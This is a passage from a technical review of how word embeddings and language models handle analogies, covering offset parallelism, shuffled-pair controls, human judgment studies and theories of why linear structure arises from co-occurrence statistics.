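(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · b*.

Replacing the second b* with b + o_b gives the decomposition of Fournier and colleagues:

(b + oₐ) · b* = b · b* + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b.

The term b · b* is the within-pair similarity, which depends on how close the answer is to b. The term oₐ · o_b is the offset similarity, which the test is supposed to measure. The last term, oₐ · b, does not contain b*, so it is the same for every candidate and cannot affect which one is chosen. The formula works for any candidate x, with x replacing b* and x − b replacing o_b. When Fournier and colleagues averaged the terms for each BATS relation in word2vec, the offset similarity was positive for every relation but almost always smaller than the within-pair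 similarity.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Linguistic Regularities in Sparse and Explicit Word Representations*, had already written the score in another way. For embeddings of length 1, the standard rule chooses the word x with the highest value of

cos(x, b) − cos(x, a) + cos(x, a*).

In other words, the sum favors words that resemble b and a* but not a. Levy and Goldberg illustrate a weakness of this sum with London : England :: Baghdad : ?, for which it returns *Mosul*, another Iraqi city, instead of *Iraq*. In their word2vec embeddings, the offset from *London* to *England* favors *Iraq* by .034, adding .023 to its score and subtracting .011 from the score of *Mosul*. But *Mosul* has a cosine of .755 with *Baghdad* and *Iraq* only .631, and this difference of .124 outweighs the offset's advantage. Levy and Goldberg proposed the rule that multiplies and divides cosines to stop one large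 similarity from dominating. Under that rule, *Iraq* scores .736 and *Mosul* scores .691.

Levy and Goldberg removed closeness from the test by comparing only the directions of x − b and a* − a. Accuracy fell from 62.70% to 14.51% on the Google set, and from 53.98% to 9.26% on a set of 8,000 grammatical questions. They attribute the drop to the many words that lie in roughly the right direction from b but are otherwise unrelated to it. A search from *king* in the direction of *woman* is likely to find female words, but not necessarily royal ones. However, direction alone did better than the standard rule, at 44.77% against 38.49%, when the task was to rank a short list of pairs that people had already matched. Fournier and colleagues agree that closeness is relevant up to a point. If *Paris* and *France* differ mainly in that one is the capital of the other, they should otherwise be similar.

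Experiments with people suggest a similar distinction: closeness to the third word helps predict which word someone will produce, but it does not make the analogy a good one. Liu and colleagues found that closeness predicts the full range of language models' answers better than the parallelogram does, just as it does for people. When the answers were rated, however, the models' advantage over people was larger where the models' answers made the two offsets more parallel, and slightly smaller where the models' answers were closer to the third word.

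### The 60-degree condition

The decomposition also gives the exact condition for passing the first hurdle in the honest test, which is that b* must rank above b. Assume again that all embeddings have length 1, as they do in most experiments. The candidate b has a similarity of 1 with itself and an offset of zero from itself, so its score is 1 + oₐ · b. The score of b* is cos(b, b*) + oₐ · o_b + oₐ · b. After canceling the shared term, b* ranks above b only if

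oₐ · o_b > 1 − cos(b, b*).

The formula for the length of an offset makes the right-hand side equal to ‖o_b‖²/2. If θ is the angle between the two offsets, the left-hand side is ‖oₐ‖ ‖o_b‖ cos θ. Dividing both sides by ‖oₐ‖ ‖o_b‖ gives

cos θ > ‖o_b‖ / (2 ‖oₐ‖).

If the offsets have equal lengths, this becomes cos θ > 1/2, so the angle between them must be less than 60 degrees. This condition doesn't depend on the distance between b and b*, so close pairs need as much agreement between their offsets as distant pairs do.

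Suppose that cos(b, b*) is 0.7, a typical value for a pair that the standard rule gets right. Both offsets are then √0.6 ≈ 0.775 units long, and their dot product must exceed 0.3 for b* to outscore b. In word2vec, the average cosine between the offsets of an inflectional relation is .295, an angle of about 73 degrees, which gives a dot product of only 0.6 × .295 = .177. Leaving out the term they share, b* scores .877 and b scores 1, so a test that allows input words as answers returns b.

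The target still moves a long way from b in this example. If oₐ is at right angles to b, the cosine between b and the target is 0.79, or about 38 degrees. The method returns b because the target moved mostly in directions that do not lead to b*.

Excluding b changes the outcome. Suppose the strongest remaining rival has a cosine of 0.5 with b and the offset doesn't change its score. The table compares the standard rule with two of Linzen's controls.

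| Target | Score of b* | Score of the rival | Score of b, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| b + oₐ (standard rule) | .877 | .5 | 1 |
| b (nearest neighbor) | .7 | .5 | 1 |
| b − oₐ (opposite direction) | .523 | .5 | 1 |

When the input words are excluded, all three targets return b*, even though one ignores the offset and another moves in the opposite direction. Without exclusion, all three return b. A step in the opposite direction could therefore find 45% of the plurals in Linzen's experiment because those plurals started out so much closer than the other candidates that they were still the nearest after the step.

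Rogers and colleagues' explanation holds in one situation, when the example pair is much closer together than the pair in question. If ‖oₐ‖ is less than half of ‖o_b‖, the condition requires a cosine above 1, which is impossible. For example, a pair with a cosine of 0.9 has an offset of length 0.45. Adding that offset to b cannot move it past the halfway point to a partner 1.10 units away, at a cosine of 0.4. Such mismatches must occur in relations whose pairs vary a lot in closeness, but Fournier and colleagues found similar offset lengths, so the mismatches are a poor explanation for the general failure.

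The analogy can still fail when the condition is met, because the condition ensures only that b* ranks above b. Either a* or a word outside the question may still rank above both. In the Baghdad example, *Mosul* beat *Iraq* under the standard rule.

### Why success nearby is not evidence of local linearity

Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy falls as the distance between b and b* grows. This is evidence against a perfect global offset, which would give high accuracy at every distance, except on questions whose answer is one of the excluded inputs. But it does not favor a local offset over no regular offset at all. Suppose a* − a pointed in a random direction and on average favored no candidate over another. The standard rule would then rank words mainly by their closeness to b, so it would still find b* often when the two are close and rarely when they are far apart.

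The bins also mix different relations. The high-similarity bins contain many inflected forms, which may be easy both because they are close and because grammatical relations are more regular than, say, the relation between an animal and its sound. Testing whether distance itself matters would require comparing close and distant pairs within a single relation.

Close pairs mostly do poorly when the input words are allowed as answers, though they should do well if short offsets are accurate because the space is nearly flat over small distances. Inflected forms are among the closest pairs in BATS, but when Rogers and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, accuracy on inflection in GloVe fell to 10.5%. The usual answer was b, so most of these offsets did not meet the condition for b* to rank above b.

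godelski was right that closeness accounts for much of the success. When the step is small, the right answer is already closer to the starting word than most other candidates are, and input exclusion removes the starting word itself. This helps the right answer win without making the offset more accurate. Fournier and Dunbar go further, writing that regular directions play only a small role in success on the standard test. That is fair for plurals and dictionary relations, but it understates the gains that Finley and colleagues measured for capitals and verb forms. Those gains are not conclusive either, because adding the offset from *London* to *England* could raise the score of every country without singling out *Iraq* as the match for *Baghdad*.

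## Do pairs in one relation share a direction beyond chance?

Offsets from countries to capitals can be roughly parallel even in an embedding that does not match any country with its own capital. It is enough for countries to lie in one region of the space and capitals in another. The offset from *France* to *Beijing* is then roughly parallel to the offset from *China* to *Paris*, because both go from the country region to the capital region.

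Two "capital of" offsets can have a high cosine just because countries lie in one region and capitals in another. Suppose *France* is at (0, 1), *China* at (0, −1), *Paris* at (10, −1) and *Beijing* at (10, 1). The true offsets are (10, −2) and (10, 2), and their cosine is 0.92. The mismatched offsets, from *France* to *Beijing* and from *China* to *Paris*, are both (10, 0), so their cosine is 1. Swapping *Paris* and *Beijing* would swap the two cosines. Both would still be above 0.9, because the countries are on the left and the capitals are on the right.

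Schluter made this objection using words for nationalities and languages. Because words with similar contexts have similar embeddings, *Frenchman*, *Spaniard* and *Dane* should form one group, and *French*, *Spanish* and *Danish* another. But that principle doesn't require *Dane* to have the same position in its group as *Danish* in the other. If we shuffled the vectors of the nationality words among themselves, the average similarity within the group would stay the same, but the analogies would no longer hold.

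The objection also applies to the plots that often accompany analogy scores, in which lines from countries to capitals run side by side. These plots usually come from principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. If the data form two separate clusters, the main direction is likely to run from one cluster to the other, and the lines will look parallel however we pair the words. Peterson and colleagues drew such plots for 20 relations and found that the lines for pairs like *farmer* and *tractor* were almost perfectly aligned, while many other relations had no clear pattern. Since workers and tools are different kinds of words, shuffled pairs might well have produced a similar picture.

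### Measuring parallelism against shuffled pairs

Fournier and colleagues proposed two scores to separate these possibilities. For a relation with N word pairs, let oᵢ be the offset of pair i, rescaled to length 1. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the average cosine between the offsets of different pairs:

OCS = 1 / (N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

The OCS is 1 if all the offsets point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated. In the example with two countries, it is 0.92 for the true pairs and 1 for the mismatched ones, so it cannot detect a correct match on its own.

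The pairing consistency score (PCS) adds the missing comparison:

1. Compute the cosine between every two true offsets. A relation with 50 pairs gives 1,225 cosines.
2. Keep the first words in place and shuffle the second words so that no true pair remains. Compute the same 1,225 cosines for the shuffled pairs.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen true cosine is higher than a randomly chosen shuffled one. Statisticians call this the area under the curve, or AUC.
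4. Repeat with 50 different shuffles and average the results.

For instance, if the true cosines are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the shuffled ones are 0.4, 0.1 and 0, the true cosine is higher in seven of the nine comparisons, so the AUC is 0.78. A PCS of 0.5 means true offsets are no more parallel than shuffled ones, and a PCS of 1 means every true cosine is higher than every shuffled one.

### Results for word embeddings

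Fournier and colleagues applied both scores to word2vec embeddings of news text, using the 40 relations in BATS. They also built artificial relations without real pairings by shuffling the second words of a relation, taking the second words from a different relation, or replacing one side with random words.

| Word pairs (word2vec) | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic facts | Dictionary relations |
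|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairs, PCS | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| True pairs, OCS | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Second words shuffled, OCS | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Second words from another relation of the same type, OCS | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Second words from a relation of another type, OCS | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| Random first words, OCS | .090 | .075 | .204 | .069 |
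| Random second words, OCS | .063 | .060 | .137 | .059 |

When both words were random, the OCS was .000, so word2vec does not make arbitrary offsets parallel. When only one word came from a real category, the OCS was above zero. In three of the four types, at least one artificial relation had a higher OCS than the true pairs. Fournier and colleagues suggest that mismatched categories may lie farther apart, which would make the offsets between them more nearly parallel.

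The PCS of every artificial relation was between .499 and .501, as expected when there is no pairing to detect. All four types of true relation scored higher, but by very different amounts. For inflection, a true cosine was higher than a shuffled one 85% of the time. For encyclopedic facts, it was higher only 56% of the time, and shuffling the answers lowered the OCS only from .198 to .170, so most of the parallelism in encyclopedic relations comes from the two classes of words. Dictionary relations have hardly any common direction, perhaps because synonyms and opposites usually belong to the same class.

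Ranking relations by raw parallelism can also put them in the wrong order. Encyclopedic facts have a higher OCS than derivation but a lower PCS, so their offsets are more parallel but carry less information about which word belongs with which. These scores are averages over ten relations, though, and some of the ten may be strong. In the experiments of Finley and colleagues, for example, capitals gained a lot from the offset.

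The same pattern holds, with some exceptions, in the other five sets of embeddings:

| Embeddings | Inflection, PCS | Derivation, PCS | Encyclopedic facts, PCS | Dictionary relations, PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| dict2vec | .700 | .630 | .628 | .534 |
| Numberbatch | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| BERT | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
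| GPT-2 | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

Numberbatch has the highest PCS for every type of relation, but on the standard analogy test it ranked fifth of the six on inflection and last on derivation. Choosing by the standard test would therefore have missed the embeddings with the most regular offsets.

### What shuffling changes

A little algebra shows what the two scores measure. Let c be the average embedding of the first words in a relation and d the average of the second words. Write each first word as c + u and its partner as d + v, so that u and v are the words' positions relative to the centers of their classes. The offset is then

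(d + v) − (c + u) = (d − c) + (v − u).

The part d − c is the step between the two classes and is the same for every pair, while v − u depends on the pair. A perfect global offset requires v = u for every pair, so the capitals must be arranged exactly as the countries are.

Shuffling the second words changes v − u but leaves the average offset at d − c. If true partners have similar positions within their classes, v − u is small for true pairs and larger for shuffled ones. The larger v − u lengthens the shuffled offsets in directions that the pairs do not share, so the cosines fall.

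If the offsets are about equally long, the OCS is roughly the share of an offset's squared length that lies along the common direction. For inflection in word2vec that share is about 30%, so the other 70% differs from pair to pair. The scores for true and shuffled pairs imply that shuffled offsets are about 1.5 times as long as true ones for inflection, but only about 1.07 times for encyclopedic facts. So the second word of an encyclopedic pair is, on average, barely closer to its partner than to the other first words in the relation.

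The PCS therefore depends partly on how close the paired words are, and this closeness also inflates scores on the standard test. Fournier and colleagues observe that the relations with the most similar partners tend to have the highest PCS. This is not a flaw in the score, because a global offset would also make true offsets shorter than shuffled ones. But a PCS well above 0.5 is also compatible with a much looser rule, b* = b + r + e, where e is a large error that differs for each pair.

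The algebra also shows why a single example pair gives a poor estimate of the common direction. For inflection, averaging the offsets of 49 pairs cancels much of what is peculiar to each. The average is about 58 degrees from the offset of the remaining pair, compared with 73 degrees for a single pair. If we rescaled the average to the length of a typical offset, it would just meet the 60-degree condition for ranking the target word above the starting word. Inflectional relations in word2vec therefore have a usable common direction, but the standard test estimates it from a single pair.

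### Similar arrangements without a shared direction

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) applies a shuffled control to newer models that embed whole texts. It pairs English sentences with their translations, then shuffles the translations, which keeps the overall difference between the languages but breaks the match in meaning. After the shuffle, the offsets aligned less well with any single component that a statistical method extracted from them. Alignment also dropped for pairs of contradictory texts, by an amount that depended on the dataset.

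Two groups of words can also have matching arrangements when their offsets are not parallel. Suppose the capitals are arranged in the same way as the countries, but rotated. The step from *France* to *China* then points in a different direction from the step from *Paris* to *Beijing*, but the angles between steps are the same in both groups. Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of match inside language models in *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*.

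One of their tests compared 18 expressions for water, such as *icy water* and *steam*, with temperatures in degrees Celsius. They represented each concept by the model's average internal state on texts that express it, minus the average on texts that do not. They then computed 49 offsets between water expressions, always from colder to warmer, and the corresponding offsets between temperatures. For example, the offset from *icy water* to *boiling water* corresponds to the offset from 1 °C to 100 °C. If the arrangements match, then when two water offsets are similar, the corresponding temperature offsets should also be similar.

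In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the rank correlation between the two sets of similarities was 0.62. When Cowley and colleagues shuffled the labels, the correlation averaged 0.31, and 95% of the shuffles gave less than about 0.41. The shuffled correlations were well above zero because two offsets that share an endpoint tend to be similar whatever the labels are, so a correlation of 0.3 here would be no better than chance.

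The matching offsets were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.07. Shifting the vector for 1 °C by the offset from *icy water* to *boiling water* would therefore bring it hardly any closer to 100 °C. Even among the water expressions, the average cosine between offsets was only 0.16, so they shared no dominant "warmer" direction.

Cowley and colleagues found similar results for three metaphors, including "argument is war", in which *attack* corresponds to *criticize* and *defend* to *justify*. The match between temperatures and water and the clear results for the metaphors also appeared in two models with 32 billion parameters. Professions did worse, although doctor : patient :: lawyer : client is a textbook analogy. Only two of the ten pairs of professions matched better than shuffled labels did. Cowley and colleagues suspect that the many other similarities between professions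 obscure the roles. The test was also weak because each profession had only six roles, which allows only 720 possible shuffles.

### Which answers people give

The parallelogram began as a model of human reasoning, so it can be tested against people's answers without a list of correct pairs. Peterson and colleagues collected about 30 answers to each of more than 800 analogy questions. For each question, they ranked the whole vocabulary twice, once by closeness to the parallelogram's target and once by closeness to b alone.

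Where the two rankings disagreed about an answer, closeness to b ranked the answer higher 53.92% of the time in word2vec and 56.76% of the time in GloVe. This crude rule had only a small advantage, but if people were following the parallelogram, it should have ranked their answers higher much more often than closeness to b did. The parallelogram did slightly better on the most common answer to each question, though the difference was not statistically significant.

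Peterson and colleagues write that GloVe captured around 80% of people's answers with its first response, which is almost certainly a slip. Liu and colleagues later analyzed the same answers and embeddings and found that the parallelogram's first choice matched 4.8% of human answers. The top 0.1% of the vocabulary, about 2,200 words, contained 78% of those answers, which is probably what the 80% figure describes.

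People who have to produce a word may settle for something related to b, so Peterson and colleagues also used ratings of relations from 665 people, which Chen and colleagues had first reported. The cosine between offsets did best on pairs like *farmer* and *tractor* but failed completely on similar words, opposites and "non-attributes" such as *harmony* and *discordant*.

The failures on similar words and opposites fit the BATS results, where dictionary relations had an OCS close to zero. The success on agents and tools is harder to interpret. Some comparisons were between two different kinds of relation, such as a worker and a tool compared with an action and its object. People rated those comparisons lower on average, and a measure that recognized only classes of words could have done the same. The non-attributes don't fit this explanation well, because a noun and an adjective also belong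 to different classes.

People's ratings also break some rules that any fixed set of distances must obey, which no choice of embedding can repair.

### Which answers people prefer

Liu and colleagues tested whether the parallelogram failed because people's answers were weak. They put 846 of the earlier questions to six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, and collected 40 answers per question from each. They then recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies on a seven-point scale and excluded the 13% who failed attention checks.

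For each question, they compared the models' lead in ratings with their lead in parallelism, measured in GloVe. A lead in parallelism one standard deviation larger went with a lead in ratings about 0.2 standard deviations larger (a standardized coefficient of about 0.2). The coefficient for closeness to the third word was −0.097. Rarer words also did better, but the effect of parallelism remained after accounting for word rarity.

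The models' lead came mainly from the long tail of weak human answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer from each side, no model had a significant overall lead, and people beat two of the six models. Parallelism still predicted which of the two answers was rated higher (coefficient about 0.2), so that finding does not depend on people's worst answers.

However, the effect is small. Across individual analogies, the correlation between parallelism and ratings was 0.19, which corresponds to less than 4% of the variation. The study also had no shuffled control, and parallelism in GloVe could be higher simply because an answer is the right kind of word. In the example with two countries, any capital would give an offset roughly parallel to the one from *France* to *Paris*. Raters presumably also prefer a wrong capital to a word that is not a capital. Some of the correlation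 may therefore reflect differences between classes of words.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the embeddings to strengthen the parallelograms would help. They assembled 4,422 related word pairs and combined them into 123,454 analogies, leaving out any pair that appeared in the answers they wanted to predict. They used these analogies to train one transformation that moved the analogies closer to parallelograms, and applied it to every GloVe vector.

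| Share of answers found by the parallelogram | Original GloVe | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Human answers, first choice | 4.8% | 9.8% |
| Human answers, top ten | 22.4% | 29.9% |
| Models' answers, first choice | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Models' answers, top ten | 27.3% | 38.0% |

One transformation helped with pairs outside its training data, so GloVe must contain information about these relations that its original offsets do not capture well. It is less clear that the gain would extend to new relations. The training pairs came from the same classification of relations as most of the test questions, so the transformation may have learned to represent those relations in particular.

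After the training, closeness to the third word still predicted the full range of human answers better than the parallelogram did. The average human answer ranked 17,800th by closeness and 39,269th by the parallelogram. But these averages depend heavily on a few extreme misses, and the worst 1% of answers account for half of the parallelogram's average. Near the top of the list, the parallelogram found more human answers than closeness did, up to rank 33 in the original embeddings and up to rank 93 after the training.

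People have a modest preference for answers that are more parallel, which agrees with the word embeddings. Many relations have a common direction in the embeddings, but it is usually weak, and it is almost absent for synonyms and opposites.

The language models do not appear to reach their answers through parallelograms in their own embeddings. Liu and colleagues extracted embeddings of single words from the layers of four of the models and repeated the test. Parallelism in GloVe predicted ratings with a coefficient of 0.193, but the coefficient was only 0.094 in Gemma 3 and between 0.033 and 0.041 in the other three. Embedding the words within the full analogy weakened the predictions further. A model can therefore give answers that form parallelograms in GloVe without forming them as clearly in its own embeddings. However, this is not strong evidence against parallelograms in these models,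 because their layers may represent isolated words poorly.

### Relations learned from examples

If an offset captures a relation only weakly, a method that learns the relation from examples may match human judgment better. *Predicting Patterns of Similarity Among Abstract Semantic Relations* (Ichien, Lu and Holyoak, 2022) tested this with word2vec. Students in two groups of about 95 each arranged 27 word pairs on a screen, placing pairs with similar relations close together. The relations included synonyms, opposites, causes, parts and wholes, and places and their products.

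Ichien and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the distances on the screen. The first joined the two words' embeddings without representing their relation, and the second used the offset. The third was BART, a model (unrelated to the language model of the same name) that had learned 79 relations from labeled word pairs. BART describes a new pair by 79 probabilities, one for each relation. It predicted the students' arrangements best, both on average and for individual students. Ichien and colleagues conclude that individual embeddings do not directly encode abstract relations, although a model can derive much about relations from them.

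Kang, Wu and Lu (2026), in *Relational Knowledge Distillation Using Fine-tuned Function Vectors*, found a similar result on the same judgments with GPT-J, a language model from 2021. A function vector summarizes the activity of a few parts of the model while it reads examples of a relation. Adding the vector to the model's internal state makes the model more likely to apply that relation to a new word. Kang and colleagues then adjusted each vector using a few more word pairs.

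Without function vectors, the model's similarities between word pairs correlated with the human judgments at 0.423 and 0.611 in the two groups. The correlations were 0.779 and 0.668 with the original function vectors, and 0.788 and 0.831 with the adjusted ones. Like an offset, a function vector is a single vector added for every pair in a relation. But it acts on the model's processing, so later layers can turn the same addition into different changes for different words.

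Neither comparison is entirely fair to the offset. BART and the adjusted function vectors both learned from the same collection of relations that supplied the test pairs, while the word2vec offsets were not trained on relations at all. The tests also used mainly abstract relations, and the offset does much better on inflection.

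## Why does training produce linear structure, and where should it break?

Word2vec and GloVe are not trained on analogies, yet for many relations, the offsets between paired words share a direction. Researchers largely agree on how training turns co-occurrence counts into vectors, but they disagree on why a change of meaning, such as male to female, should affect those counts in the same way for every pair of words that differs by it. The answer determines whether we should expect a global offset.

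### From word counts to offsets

The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, gives each word two vectors. The word vector represents the word itself, and the context vector represents it as a neighbor of other words. Users normally keep only the word vectors. Training uses real pairs of neighboring words, with k random pairs for each real one. It adjusts the vectors so that 1/(1 + e^(−w·c)) matches the probability that a pair is real, where w is the word vector of one word in the pair and c is the context vector of the other.

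Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), worked out which vectors do this best. Suppose two words appear together N times in the text, while chance predicts E times. The program then meets the pair N times as a real pair and about kE times as a random one, so the odds that it is real are N to kE. In the formula above, those odds equal e^(w·c). Taking logs gives

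w · c = log(N/E) − log k = PMI − log k.

If a pair appears 60 times where chance predicts 10, and k is 5, the odds are 60 to 50 and w · c is log 1.2, or about 0.18. Training therefore factorizes a table of PMI values, with a row for each word and a column for each context word, by finding vectors whose inner products approximate the entries. GloVe factorizes a similar table of logged counts.

The match would be exact only if the vectors had enough dimensions for every inner product to take its best value independently. Real embeddings have far fewer. Levy and Goldberg used a vocabulary of 189,533 words from Wikipedia and at most 1,000 dimensions. With k = 5, the training objective was 36% away from its best possible value for 500-dimensional vectors and 7% away for 1,000-dimensional vectors. Frequent pairs count for more in the objective, so errors on rare pairs can be larger.

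Subtracting two rows of the table shows what an offset contains. For any context word χ,

(woman − man) · c_χ = log [ p(χ | woman) / p(χ | man) ],

where p(χ | woman) is the probability of finding χ near *woman*. The overall frequency of χ and the term log k both cancel. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives some examples. Words like *sleep* and *food* are about as likely near *man* as near *woman*, so the ratio is close to 1 and its log is close to 0. Words like *he*, *she* and *dress* have ratios further from 1.

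If the ratio for *queen* and *king* equals the ratio for *woman* and *man* for every context word, the two offsets have the same inner product with every context vector. If the context vectors also span the space, the offsets must be equal. *GloVe: Global Vectors for Word Representation* (2014) proposed that analogies correspond to equal ratios, and *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) proved it for word2vec embeddings that factorize the table exactly.

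Equal ratios for every context word is a strong condition. Lee also lists *Elizabeth* and *Henry* among the words whose ratios differ from 1. *Elizabeth* presumably has a much stronger association with *queen* relative to *king* than with *woman* relative to *man*, which would be enough to make the offsets differ.

### What equal offsets require of the counts

Ethayarajh and colleagues express the parallelogram in terms of a quantity they call co-occurrence shifted PMI:

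csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y).

This is the log of p(x | y) · p(y | x), so it is high when each word often appears near the other. Under their assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls in a straight line as csPMI rises, so conditions on distances become conditions on counts. For one vector r to carry every first word x in a relation to its partner y, their theorem requires that:

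- csPMI(x, y) is the same for every pair, which makes all the offsets equally long
- for any two pairs, the csPMI of the two first words equals the csPMI of the two second words
- the four words of any two pairs lie in one plane

The proof assumes that the factorization is exact, that context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors, and that every word is equally likely to appear near itself. Even then, the three conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient. Suppose one pair of words is at (0, 0) and (3, 1) and another is at (1, 1) and (4, 0). All four points lie in a plane and opposite sides have equal lengths, but the segments joining each pair cross, so their offsets, (3, 1) and (3, −1), differ.

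Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the first condition on the 14 relations in the Google set, using Wikipedia text. If equal csPMI matters, relations whose pairs vary more in csPMI should score lower on the standard analogy test. Six of the relations illustrate the results.

| Relation | Variance of csPMI | Median count of a pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of well-known countries | 0.345 | 3,436.5 | 95.4% |
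| Singular and plural nouns | 0.590 | 342.5 | 87.7% |
| Past tense | 1.022 | 444 | 65.1% |
| Male and female family words | 2.897 | 1,855 | 83.6% |
| Cities and states | 2.979 | 4,483 | 74.4% |
| Countries and currencies | 4.008 | 19 | 9.2% |

Across all 14 relations, the correlation between csPMI variance and accuracy was −0.70. Without currencies, it weakens to −0.57, and currencies appear so rarely near their countries that their vectors are probably just noisy. The standard rule solves most of the family analogies even though their csPMI varies a lot, as we would expect from a test that accepts unequal offsets. In a more direct check on randomly chosen word pairs, squared distance had a correlation of 0.502 with negative csPMI, so distances are related to counts, but only loosely.

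The theorem does not predict a global offset, because it only restates the claim in terms of counts and gives no reason why *France* and *Paris* should have the same csPMI as *Australia* and *Canberra*. In the data, csPMI varied across word pairs in every relation. Fournier and Dunbar also doubt the condition that the words lie in one plane, because real offsets are so far from parallel.

### Paraphrases

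Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, start from meaning instead, calling two sets of words paraphrases if the same words tend to appear around them. For instance, *king* paraphrases {*man*, *royal*} if the words found near *king* are those found where *man* and *royal* appear together. On this account, king − man + woman gives *queen* because {*king*, *woman*} paraphrases {*queen*, *man*}.

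They derive an equation for the error, queen − (king − man + woman), which they split into two kinds of terms. The paraphrase error has one entry for each context word χ:

log [ p(χ | queen, man) / p(χ | king, woman) ].

The dependence errors measure how far *king* and *woman* are from appearing independently of each other, and likewise *queen* and *man*. The errors from the two pairs have opposite signs, so they cancel if *king* is related to *woman* in much the same way as *queen* is to *man*.

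For full rows of the PMI table, this equation is true of any four words. It would still hold if we replaced *queen* with *banana*, but the errors would be larger. The theory's claim is therefore that the errors are small for genuine analogies. It also assumes that the step from PMI rows to word2vec vectors approximately preserves sums, and that the corpus is large enough for every relevant combination of words to occur. It drops some assumptions of other theories, such as that word and context vectors are identical. In practice they must differ, because identical vectors cannot produce typical PMI tables.

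Allen and Hospedales illustrated the equation with a single example, *man*, *king* and *woman*, which is the one most likely to work. They used text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia, and *queen* had the smallest total error of the candidate answers they plotted.

The theory predicts one offset for a whole relation, apart from dependence errors, but largely because of how it defines an analogy. Allen and Hospedales define an analogy as a set of word pairs in which adding one fixed set of words and removing another turns each first word into its partner. If changing *bull* into *cow* takes different words from changing *man* into *woman*, the two pairs do not form an analogy in this sense. The theory therefore explains why analogous pairs would have matching offsets, but not how many male-female pairs are analogous.

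Fournier and Dunbar tested the account on text8 with 500-dimensional word2vec embeddings. They first checked whether a linear map from PMI rows reproduces the embeddings. The correlation between predicted and actual vectors averaged 0.643 for the 10,000 most frequent words and was 0.825 for *king*. They thought this might be good enough for the theory.

The paraphrases did much worse. Of the word pairs that the theory needs for BATS, such as {*king*, *woman*}, only 16% appeared together within a window of five words. Yet embeddings trained with the same window reached the usual scores on BATS. For each pair that did occur, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the roughly 100 million possible pairs of frequent words by how well they paraphrased it. In nearly every relation, the correct pair's average rank was in the millions. It ranked very low even among pairs that shared a word with it.

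Sparse data must account for part of this. When a context word appeared with one set but never with the other, the error was infinite, and Fournier and Dunbar replaced it with the log of 10¹⁵, about 35. For one inflectional relation, the average size of the paraphrase error was 177, which 26 such context words would be enough to produce. The errors might shrink in a much larger corpus. But the embeddings were trained only on text8, and they captured its regularities even though the counts did not contain good paraphrases. So the counts of ordinary word pairs must contain whatever produces those regularities.

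### Words as bundles of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues explain why the ratios might be equal. They treat each word as a list of d binary attributes, such as royal or not royal, and assume that each attribute affects the word's neighbors independently of the others. In the simplest case, attribute k has a strength s between 0 and 1. Two words that agree on the attribute co-occur 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ on it co-occur 1 − s times as often.

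The factors multiply, so if royalty has strength 0.5 and gender 0.2, *king* and *queen*, which agree on royalty and differ on gender, co-occur 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 times as often as they would by chance, ignoring other attributes. Changing a word from male to female raises its co-occurrence with a female context word by a factor of 1.2/0.8 = 1.5. This factor is the same for *king*, *actor* and *bull*, so the ratios are equal, as the GloVe conjecture requires.

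Taking logs turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. We can then reproduce the PMI table, apart from a constant, by giving each word one coordinate per attribute. The coordinate is +√γ or −√γ, where

γ = ½ log [ (1 + s) / (1 − s) ].

For gender, γ is 0.203 and the coordinate is ±0.45, so changing any word's gender moves it 0.90 along the gender axis and along no other axis. This offset is strictly global because the attributes are independent.

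Training can find the same structure in real embeddings, even though they do not come with one labeled axis per attribute. A symmetric table is a weighted sum of simpler patterns. These patterns are its eigenvectors, each of which assigns one value to every word, and the weights are its eigenvalues. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier result that models like word2vec learn the patterns with the largest eigenvalues in a table close to PMI. In the attribute model, the PMI table contains only one pattern for each attribute and one for the constant, so d + 1 dimensions are enough to hold them all.

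If we factorize the raw ratio P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) instead of its log, the table also contains patterns for products of attributes. Suppose three attributes have strengths 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3. The pattern for the product of the first two has strength 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, so it enters the embedding before the third attribute. Once product patterns enter, flipping one attribute has different effects on different words, so the offset is no longer global even though the attributes are independent.

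Korchinski and colleagues tested these predictions on Wikipedia, using a 10,000-word vocabulary and the Google set. As predicted, embeddings built from the log table solved more analogies than those built from raw ratios, and their accuracy leveled off as dimensions were added.

The model also explains a result that puzzled earlier theorists. In 2020, Hsiao-Yu Chiang and colleagues found that analogies still hold when no sentence in the corpus contains both words of a pair, such as *king* and *queen*. With eight attributes, the model has 256 words and a table of 65,536 entries. Only 256 of these are for pairs that differ in gender alone, so erasing them hardly changes the strongest patterns. Nearly all the evidence for the gender direction comes from other entries, such as those for *king* with *he* and *queen* with *she*. Korchinski and colleagues erased the corresponding entries from the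 Wikipedia table and saw little loss of accuracy.

In simulations, the linear structure also persisted despite random noise and a vocabulary that, like those of real languages, lacked words for most combinations of attributes. With 12 attributes and only 15% of the possible words, analogies still worked very well.

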